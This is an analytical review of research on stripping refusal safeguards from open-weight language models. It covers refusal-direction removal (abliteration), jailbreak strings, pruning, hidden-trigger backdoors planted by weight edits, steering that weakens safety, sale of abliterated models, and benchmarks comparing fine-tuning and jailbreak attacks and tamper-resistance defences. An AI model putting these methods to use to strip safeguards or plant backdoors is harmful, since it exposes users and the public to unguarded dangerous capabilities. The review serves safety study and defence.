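In two dimensions, if *r̂* is (1, 0) and *x* is (3, 4), removing the component of *x* along *r̂* leaves (0, 4). In a space with thousands of dimensions, the operation still removes only one, which may be why it does so little damage to the model's other abilities.

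The researchers tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Unaltered, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Once the researchers removed the direction, refusals fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since the researchers could turn refusal both off and on, the direction must help cause refusals, not just accompany them.

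The same direction may also explain how some jailbreak prompts work. Arditi and colleagues took a string of characters that gradient search had found for the smallest Qwen model and added it to 128 harmful instructions. With the string added, the model's activations extended hardly any further along the refusal direction than they did for harmless instructions. A random string of the same length did not have this effect. The test covered only one string on one small model, but it suggests that adding a nonsense string to a prompt can suppress the same signal as editing the weights.

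### Refusals and general ability after the edit

Removing the direction from the activations is a form of activation steering. Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the weights, a method now called abliteration. They compared the edited models with existing jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

| Share of harmful requests answered | No attack | Edited, with the default system prompt | Edited, without it |
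|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On Qwen 7B and 14B, this edit did about as well as gradient search, which had to compute a new string for every request. On Llama 2, it did badly with Meta's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety instructions, and better without it. Further tests suggested that the prompt's wording wasn't the whole reason. With the prompt in place, Llama 2 could still decline many requests after the edit, so it presumably had some other way of refusing. That didn't protect it much, since anyone who has the weights can delete the system prompt.

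The jailbreak tax was small. For the largest model in each family, scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by −1.4 to +0.1 percentage points, and scores on grade-school maths by −0.7 to +1.5. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse, so a change there is less surprising. They also consider all their measures of quality flawed.

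Other researchers have had mixed results with edited models. Dombrowski and colleagues saw hardly any loss of quality, while the published abliterated models that Russinovich and colleagues tested did worse overall than fine-tuned ones. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that abliteration is uncertain on the largest models and can measurably degrade them. Some of this variation probably comes from who did the editing, because anyone can label an upload "abliterated".

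### One direction or several

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds, including refusals of unsafe requests, requests the model can't carry out, and requests too vague to answer. It found a separate direction for each kind rather than a single direction for all refusals, and the safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. Steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and needlessly refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core that all the kinds share, with features specific to each kind affecting the style of the refusal. Removing one direction still left other components of refusal in the model.

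*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two earlier findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Arditi and colleagues had written that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning.

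Removing one direction is often still enough for an attacker to suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) extracted a refusal direction in the same basic way from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and used steering and removal to check that it behaved as expected. But results vary on newer reasoning models. Struppek and colleagues found abliteration more effective on GPT-OSS-120B than on Qwen3-Next Thinking. A model that spreads refusal over several components should be harder to edit cleanly, and some developers now train models with that aim.

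### Steering every time, or editing once

The edit works because the activations are a running total of what the layers add. If no layer can add anything along *r̂*, the total never extends in that direction. After the edit, each matrix *W*′ that contributes to the total satisfies

*r̂* · (*W*′*h*) = 0

for every possible input *h*. Arditi and colleagues prove that this is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction from the activations each time the model runs. The model gives the same answers either way, but an attacker needs different things for each.

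| | Activation steering | Editing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Control of the software running the model | A copy of the weights |
| Data | A few hundred instructions, with no answers | The same |
| Computing | Little to find the direction, then about the normal cost of running the model | Under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights |
| Skill | Working with a model's activations and modifying the software that runs it | Working with a model's activations and weights, but only for the first person |
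| Duration | As long as someone keeps applying it | Permanent |
| What a second user needs | The direction and compatible software | The edited file |

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose between them. Fine-tuning usually also requires a harmful answer for each request, which the attacker has to write or generate. Editing the weights saves the work of collecting those answers and running a training job. It doesn't save money, since Volkov fine-tuned a model of the same size for under $2.50 in the same year.

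Steering adds almost no computation. A model with 70 billion weights uses about 140 billion operations per token. Removing one direction from a list of 8,000 numbers takes about 32,000 operations, so doing it 200 times per token would add less than 0.01%. Software compatibility is a bigger problem. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that programs built to run models quickly rely on a fixed sequence of calculations, which steering interrupts. A model with edited weights runs in the same programs as the original.

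An employee who controls a company's servers could in principle steer a closed model without copying its weights, much as someone inside xAI apparently changed Grok's system prompt. The person running the model can also apply steering weakly or only to some requests, and can turn it off again. For most attackers with an open-weight model, these advantages matter less than having an edited model file that works for anyone who downloads it.

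### Pruning and other small edits

An attacker can also remove or weaken individual parts of the network, as in several 2024 studies that Arditi and colleagues describe. Wei and colleagues identified neurons and other small components that were critical to safety. Deleting, or pruning, these components weakened the safeguards but left the model useful. Li and colleagues switched off selected neurons in each layer to change how often a model refused, though the effect on its general performance was unclear. Lee and colleagues undid training against toxic language by rescaling a small number of weights.

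All of these methods require the weights and enough examples to work out which components matter. They take more skill than using an existing abliteration tool, because the attacker has to separate the components that produce refusals from those that do other useful work. There is also much less evidence that they work reliably across many models. Toxic language is a narrower problem than refusal, so the rescaling result might not carry over.

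More selective editing may still have an advantage. Sun and colleagues argue that ordinary steering disturbs too much of the model because it treats every component alike, when only a few produce a given behaviour. Their method uses a steering direction to decide which components to edit and by how much. When they used it to make models safer, it did 17.2% better on safety than the best steering method at the same level of general performance. Selective editing may not help as much with removing safeguards, but the result shows that a simple edit to the whole model isn't necessarily the best available.

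### Edits that plant a hidden trigger

An edit can also plant a backdoor, so that the model keeps refusing until it receives the attacker's signal. This is of little use to someone who only wants answers for themselves, since an ordinary abliterated model gives those without a signal, but it could help someone who wants other people to adopt a model that looks safe. That attacker needs the weights, a way to tie the change in behaviour to the signal, and a victim who will install the file. Finding the victim may be the hardest part, and it doesn't depend on computing resources.

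The clearest evidence on how well a trigger can hide comes from fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its trigger worked most of the time but not reliably, and the backdoor barely affected the results of an ordinary safety test. A backdoor planted by editing weights could perform better or worse. Arditi and colleagues mention the "Trojan Activation Attack" by Wang and Shu (2024), which adds steering directions while the model runs. That attack requires control of the running system, whereas an edit to the weights would be stored in the model file.

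A company that downloads a model from a stranger therefore has reason to check where the file came from as well as how it behaves. If the original model's publisher lists a digital fingerprint for its files, comparing fingerprints will show whether someone changed them, but not what the change does.

### When the provider does the steering

Companies can steer their own models for legitimate purposes, such as making them refuse fewer harmless requests or answer more often in a fixed format, and steering takes far fewer resources than retraining. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, February 2026) showed that steering for these purposes can make a model much easier to jailbreak.

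They tested three open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. One steering direction made the models more compliant, and the researchers derived it from 100 harmless instructions. Another encouraged answers in JSON, a format that other software can read. Both did what they were meant to do:

| | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance steering | Valid JSON, before and after format steering |
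|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% |

Xiong and colleagues then put 400 harmful requests to the steered models, directly and through three automated jailbreak methods. The attacker could only send prompts and read the replies, and had no control over the steering. Compliance steering made all three models more vulnerable, and in some cases it raised the attack success rate under jailbreaks to nearly 99%.

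Steering a model towards compliance unsurprisingly also weakens its refusals of harmful requests. The JSON result is more worrying, because a file format has no obvious connection with safety. Xiong and colleagues found that steering mainly changes the first few tokens of the reply and makes an opening refusal less likely. Prefilling exploits the same weakness. They also found that steering moved the model's representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones.

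The three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and they had no classifiers around them. A large company's outer safeguards would still screen the requests and answers. But the study shows that a provider can make its own product less safe without changing any weights, and that testing the model before steering wouldn't detect the change.

If a closed provider let customers choose how to steer its model, it could offer a fixed menu of settings and test each one against jailbreaks first. Letting customers combine settings would require much more testing, since ten on/off settings give 1,024 combinations, before counting different strengths. The provider could keep the testing manageable by limiting which combinations it allows.

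Letting customers upload their own directions would be much riskier. It would give them part of the access that comes with full weights, the ability to change activations. A provider might try to block any direction that resembles the one for refusal. But how far steering pushes the model along *r̂* depends on both the direction *v* and the strength *α*:

shift along *r̂* = *α* (*v* · *r̂*)

A direction that barely overlaps with the refusal direction can still suppress refusal if the steering strength is high enough, so the provider would have to limit the product of overlap and strength. Even that might fail if refusal involves several directions. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2025) in which steering in random directions broke a model's safeguards, so keeping the refusal direction secret wouldn't be enough either.

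A steering service is best compared to a fine-tuning service. In both cases the provider would have to test the altered model and run classifiers on its output, and couldn't rely on inspecting what the customer uploads. Steering might be harder to inspect, since a direction is a list of numbers that a person can't read the way they could read a file of training examples.

### From a research result to a download

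In 2024, finding and removing a refusal direction required researchers who understood how language models work internally. Now a person who wants a model with its refusal direction removed, known as an abliterated model, can usually download one. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by 2026. WYSU (2026) reports that abliterated models there now outnumber those stripped of safeguards by other methods.

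Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported a slightly higher figure in November 2026. More than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Such counts rely on uploaders' own labels, so they miss stripped models without a label, and they presumably include many repackaged copies of the same model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which examined 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, also found a growing number of altered models.

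Much of the growth comes from automation. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a free program that removes safeguards, says people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models*. The download count may exceed the number of users, since one person or automated system can download a model many times. Weidmann also says he removed the safeguards from a version of Google's Gemma within 90 minutes of its release. In 2024, a good altered version of Llama 3 70B took up to 20 days to appear.

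The researchers did the work that ENISA calls identification, and the software has reduced what it calls exploitation to running a program. Someone who downloads the resulting model can skip even that step. They need only the skill to run an open model, which many hobbyists have, and a computer powerful enough to run it.

Removing the safeguards from the largest models, and running those models, is harder but still possible. GLM-5.3, released in August 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build working cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the difference between the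 models is large and fits earlier evidence on open and closed models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the analysis, estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200. That is at least 240 times the cost of editing a 70-billion-weight model in 2024, but much less than most organisations would spend on a single server.

The stripped model would be capable. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 test attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56.

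### A stripped model as a service

Customers can now also use a model with its refusals removed without supplying the hardware. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a version of GLM-5.3 around the start of September 2026, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company says it found and removed the mechanisms behind refusal, and it advertises the model for offensive hacking and security testing. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) adds that the company doesn't offer the edited weights for download, but runs the model itself and sells access through an API. Access costs $20 a month, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). A cheaper version followed in October, according to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted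 AI‘* (Wright, 2026).

The service requires only a subscription and the ability to type a request. Customers need no weights, training data, processors or knowledge of how models work. They lose the privacy of running a model at home, so a criminal has to weigh the convenience against leaving a record with an American business. The company told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, so it evidently has some way of enforcing limits.

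The company claims the original model's reasoning and coding skills carry over unchanged. That may be roughly true, given the small losses in the 2024 tests, but those tests covered older models and short questions, and small errors would be more likely to matter in a long cyberattack.

Some people with lawful aims want models with refusal suppressed. Many customers complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused innocent questions about cybersecurity and biology, and a security tester may need a model that will attack a system with its owner's permission. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Gizmodo, called it "alarming" that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. The federal government's plan for pre-release safety checks is voluntary and exempts open models.

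Hugging Face has responded case by case to models stripped of their safeguards. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but Stokel-Walker points out that removing safeguards doesn't by itself prove any of those aims. In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and left others up. In November it still hosted several other models that their creators market for cyberattacks.

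Weidmann argues that removing safeguards merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could do the work themselves, but distinguishes that from handing the models to everyone. His distinction seems more useful for judging what a platform can achieve. Taking down a file makes access harder for people who can only copy an existing one, though it doesn't stop anyone who can make another. It has little effect if a near-identical file stays up. The creator of the deleted model still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could download after accepting its conditions.

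## Many attacks tried on the same models

Two studies of prefilling reached very different results. Struppek and colleagues got answers to nearly every harmful request from most of the large models they examined closely, using 23 ways of starting the reply. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tried prefilling on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, where it raised the success rate by less than ten percentage points at best. The studies used different models, and probably different openings and numbers of tries. Neither result alone is enough to compare prefilling with other attacks, but the second study also tried abliteration on the same models and found it much more effective.

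### Why figures from separate studies don't line up

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate of harmful answers depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumptions about what the attacker can do, and how the testers sample requests and answers. The same model can therefore have different measured rates in different tests.

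Researchers can isolate the effect of the scoring rule by giving the same answers to several judges. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,080 answers from two small Llama models, half produced by gradient search and half by removing the refusal direction. All eight automated judges scored removing the direction as far more successful, but on Llama 3 8B the gap was 58 percentage points with one judge and 91 with another.

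Smaller differences were less reliable. Under gradient search, Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable by one judge's scores (4.4% against 1.9%), while Llama 3 appeared more vulnerable by those of OpenAI's moderation tool (7.7% against 3.5%). A person who labelled the same answers saw little difference. The moderation tool had flagged many of Llama 3's refusals as harmful, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

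Automated judges do worse on unusual text, and some attacks produce a lot of it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with people's labels on 6,642 answers. When half of the answers were harmful, many judges did little better than guessing. On one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request, so it has many chances to get a harmless answer that the judge marks as harmful. The study probably makes judges look worse than they are in general, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

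Compute budgets differ just as much. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured the computation for several attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. One step of gradient search took about 330 TFLOPs, while generating another 256-token answer took 3.8. A study that allowed one attack 100 gradient steps and another 100 answers would give the first nearly 90 times as much computation.

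### Eleven attacks on versions of Llama 3

Che and colleagues removed many of these differences by running eleven attacks on models all derived from Llama 3 8B. In 65 of the models, training had suppressed knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Sixty-four of these were training snapshots, eight from each of eight suppression methods, and the last was a model that other researchers had published. To test refusals, they used nine more models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything.

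Five of the attacks changed only the input. Two used gradients to search for an effective string of characters, one searched using the model's word probabilities, one had a second model write and revise the wording, and one was a prompt written by hand. The other six were tampering attacks. Two disturbed the activations, one pruned 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model, either on harmless text or on material related to the suppressed knowledge or refusals. Every attack had to work across many questions, so an attacker couldn't tailor it to each one.

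Che and colleagues rated representation rerouting the best method for suppressing this knowledge without damaging the model. It lowered the biology test score from 70% to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised the score to only 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

The other methods gave similar results. After the best input attack, the best snapshot from each method scored between 27% and 39%. After the best tampering attack, seven of the eight scored between 57% and 71%. The exception, TAR, reached only 36%, but that model already had trouble producing fluent text before any attack.

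The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models. This is strong evidence, but it amounts to fewer than 65 separate tests because snapshots from the same training run resemble each other. Its strength depends more on the number of suppression methods tested, which was eight.

The comparison also depends on how good the input attacks were. For a harder test, Che and colleagues used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only the authors connected with the Institute knew about. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

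On the refusal-trained models, fine-tuning beat all five public input attacks in eight of nine cases, and the exception was the model that already complied. But fine-tuning didn't generally beat Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that spreads a request over several turns of conversation. A specialist's prompts can therefore rival fine-tuning, and the results for the five public attacks probably understate how effective prompting can be.

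### How little training reversed the suppression

Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes some runs of 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples. The main conclusion still holds, because a single step on 64 examples raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

That step used biology papers chosen because they were not hazardous, so it could hardly have taught the model what it recovered.

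### Counting the computation

Che and colleagues also counted how many forward and backward passes each attack ran through the model. A forward pass processes text and produces predictions. A backward pass calculates how changing the input, activations or weights would alter those predictions, and takes about twice as much computation.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
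| Older gradient search (AutoPrompt) | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 1,920 | 0 |
| Search using word probabilities | 630 | 0 |
| Prompt written by hand | 0 | 0 |
| Disturbing the activations | 600 | 600 |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

By this count, sixteen steps of fine-tuning used as much compute as 48 forward passes, less than a hundredth of what GCG needed. The real advantage is smaller because each fine-tuning pass handles a whole batch of texts. With batches of eight, sixteen steps run 128 texts forward and backward, equivalent to 384 single forward passes. If each of GCG's passes handled one text, GCG still used about 13 times as much compute as fine-tuning. Some tampering took no less compute than prompting. Disturbing the activations used about as much as having a second model rewrite the prompt, and nearly three times as much as the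 search using word probabilities.

The zero for the handwritten prompt again leaves out human work. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would also count as zero by the same kind of measure.

Whether fine-tuning or jailbreaking takes less compute also depends on how many requests the attacker has. With the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 8 billion weights on 128 texts of 512 tokens takes about 3,100 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured jailbreaks on Tulu 3, which is the same size. For its final version, reaching a 50% success rate took about 504 TFLOPs per request with gradient search and 26 with templates. One round of fine-tuning therefore takes about as much compute as six requests with gradient search or 120 with templates, and the attacker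 doesn't have to repeat it for later requests. For models of this size, though, both attacks take a trivial amount of compute.

### Three components behind eleven attacks

Che and colleagues tested how much the results of eleven attacks overlap, using principal component analysis, which summarises many related measurements with a few combinations of them. The measurements for each of the 65 models were the gains in its biology score under each attack. If each attack exploited a completely different weakness, a model's results under ten of them would not help predict its result under the eleventh.

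The analysis finds the weighted combination of attacks along which the models differ most, then the next most important one, and so on. If λ₁ is the variation along the first combination, λ₂ along the second, and so on to λ₁₁, the first three account for a share of

(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₁₁) = 0.89

Three components for each model preserve 89% of the variation in the full table. The first component mainly separates fine-tuning on biology texts from all the other attacks. The input attacks gave very similar results, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, while the tampering attacks varied more.

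Che and colleagues take this to mean that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. That may be right, but the 89% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis gives more weight to attacks whose effects vary widely. On the best snapshots, tampering raised scores by up to 47 points and input attacks by up to 14, so a few fine-tuning attacks could account for most of the variation. For the nine refusal-trained models, three components accounted for 96% of the variation, but a high figure is less surprising with so few models.

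Because of this overlap, a company can tamper with its own model before release to estimate how well it would resist jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from any input attack. Including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest improvement. Their more useful finding is that fine-tuning usually did at least as well as the best input attack, so it gives the company a cautious estimate.

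### TamperBench: forty tries at every attack

An attack with fixed training settings can succeed on one model and fail on another just because the settings suit the first one better. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for good settings separately for each model. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

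Of the nine attacks, two fine-tuned the model on harmless text, as an honest user might. Three fine-tuned it on harmful examples, which were in French for one of the attacks. Three were kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which FAR.AI had developed against companies' fine-tuning services. The ninth disturbed the activations at the input without changing the weights. For each fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, for a total of 6,720 runs. The activation attack took seven or eight times as much computation, so it used fixed settings.

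Hossain and colleagues scored the tampered models with StrongREJECT, the test from the earlier jailbreak-tuning study. With *r* as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* as the judge's ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is, the score is

(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and a complete, convincing answer scores 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875. A model's result is its average score over all the requests, so 0.74 doesn't mean it answered 74% of them.

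The researchers then took the highest-scoring settings that made the model lose at most 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. A model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5% after tampering. Without this limit, the search sometimes picked a model that complied but had lost most of its ability. For example, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% under full fine-tuning.

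The limit can't be applied precisely because the test used only 560 questions. A score near 45% therefore has a margin of error of about four points, almost as large as the permitted loss. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error, but a few of the winning settings may still have met the limit by chance.

Every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74. For the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defences, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The smallest models scored lower without refusing more. After tampering, the smallest Qwen base model refused about as often as the 8B one but wrote worse answers.

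### Why jailbreak-tuning usually came first

One form of jailbreak-tuning got the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, although its lead was small.

| Attack | Average score across the models |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples in French | 0.76 |
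| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | 0.76 |

The best-performing form of jailbreak-tuning uses a prompt that makes being helpful conflict with avoiding harm. Such a prompt already works on some models without any training, so the fine-tuning has less to change. The familiar wording may also act as a cue to comply. This explanation is plausible, but Hossain and colleagues didn't test it. The other two forms of jailbreak-tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, so the choice of prompt seems to matter more than the general method.

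A lead of 0.02 is also smaller than the effect of changing the judge. When Hossain and colleagues rescored the answers with a second StrongREJECT judge, a small model trained for the purpose, Llama 3 8B's average under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76. For an attacker, the top three methods are practically tied, and ordinary fine-tuning is the simplest.

TamperBench is better at showing that models are vulnerable than at ranking them. As Kaur explains, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models does not help tell them apart. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights all averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 under malicious attacks, which is too close to rank them by safety.

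Measuring the effort an attack needs would separate the models better. Two models can get the same score even if one lost its safeguards after ten training steps and the other after a thousand, and TamperBench allowed up to 1,024. *TamperTest*, another set of tests for open models, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the measurements into a single figure for tamper resistance. This figure is closer to a work factor because it reflects how long the safeguards last.

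### Larger models, less skilled attackers and guarded chatbots

Larger models don't seem to be better protected from these attacks. In a preliminary test with 30 tries and 64 harmful examples, LoRA fine-tuning brought Llama 3 70B to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Repeating the full search on one of today's largest open models would take far more compute.

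The scores reflect what a patient attacker with some skill could achieve. Someone who made a single attempt with poorly chosen settings would probably do worse. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trying 20 random settings for abliteration achieved on average only 60% of the success rate of the full search. But repeated attempts on small models are inexpensive. Forty fine-tuning runs on Llama 3 8B would cost less than $20 at the price Volkov reported, which was under 50 cents a run. Hossain and colleagues have also published their software, which runs the search automatically.

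Neither large comparison included abliteration, the most common safety removal method among models on Hugging Face. The smaller studies suggest that it is roughly as effective as fine-tuning and much more effective than gradient search and prefilling. They don't show which of the first two is more effective, since a difference of a few points could come from the judge or the settings.

Both comparisons also give the attacker full access to the weights. In Che and colleagues' study, the model's own training was the only defense, even against the input attacks. No classifier screened the prompts, and no company could close the attacker's account. Two of the five input attacks were gradient searches, which need the weights. The finding that fine-tuning worked best on 64 of 65 models therefore helps someone who has already downloaded a model choose an attack. It doesn't show whether jailbreaking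 a guarded chatbot would have taken that person more effort, because neither study attacked one.

A direct test would give the same team the same harmful task, once with a guarded chatbot and once with an open model, and record all the resources it used each time. The test would also have to compare the quality of the help, since the chatbot might be more capable.

Even the simpler comparison among tampering attacks is mostly missing for the strongest open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that most technical reports from these models' developers include no tampering tests. Trying every possible attack would take too much computing power, but a few rounds of fine-tuning would take very little compared with training the model.

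## Safeguards built to survive tampering

Fine-tuning or abliteration can strip the refusals from an ordinary open-weight model for a few dollars. Developers can't stop people who have the weights from changing them, but they may be able to make the change more expensive or the result less useful. Tamper resistance is how much tampering a model's safeguards withstand while the model stays useful. The definition must include usefulness because otherwise a developer could make any model perfectly resistant by overwriting its weights with random numbers. An attacker with enough computing power can also train a new model without safeguards, which limits how much developers can raise the cost of getting one.

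### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how well the attack worked. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, and repeats the whole process up to 750 times with different attacks.

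If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, training looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ · E[*D*(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *K*(θ)

Here *D* measures how far the attack succeeded, E averages over the simulated attacks, and *K* measures the damage to the model's ordinary abilities. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

The choice of *D* strongly affects how well the defense works. When the researchers rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's error, it learned to cause large errors in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding the model for uncertainty about dangerous text, which meant spreading its probability over many possible next tokens. This eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

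Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The undefended model scored 70.5% on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, where guessing gets 25%. An older suppression method lowered the score to 31.2%, but the attacks brought it back to 64.9% on average. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after them. TAR also removed a lot of harmless knowledge, lowering the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was less reliable against LoRA and against some attacks whose settings differed from those simulated during training.

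TAR did much less to protect refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's conversation rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Outside evaluations of TAR have been less favorable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left it out of their experiments in *Deep Ignorance* because it was expensive and delicate to train. They cite two independent studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. In one of these, the comparison by Che and colleagues, TAR still resisted better than the other methods.

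### Making harmful training backfire

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Their method, SEAM, is meant to make that fine-tuning ruin the model.

Fine-tuning relies on a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the model's error on a set of examples. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient for harmful examples and *g*ₒ the gradient for ordinary ones. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes the error on ordinary text by about

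−η (*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ)

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions. The product in brackets is then negative, so every step that makes the model better at harmful answers also makes it worse at ordinary ones. SEAM also raises the model's initial error on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model.

The defence made Llama 2 7B only slightly less useful, lowering its average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then attacked the model by training it on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. Mild versions of the attack left its answers mostly harmless, while the most aggressive version reduced its general score to below 30%, which is close to chance on some tests.

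Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's harmfulness score rose above 10% while its general score stayed above 30%. No attack in their main comparison met both conditions, but one in a separate test did. That test used harmful examples from categories the defence hadn't trained on, and the mildest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7% and left the general score at 49.7%. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1% under the same attack, so SEAM still helped. Wang and colleagues didn't test very large models and leave open whether an attacker could design the training to preserve the model's abilities.

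### Thousands of examples, several hundred steps

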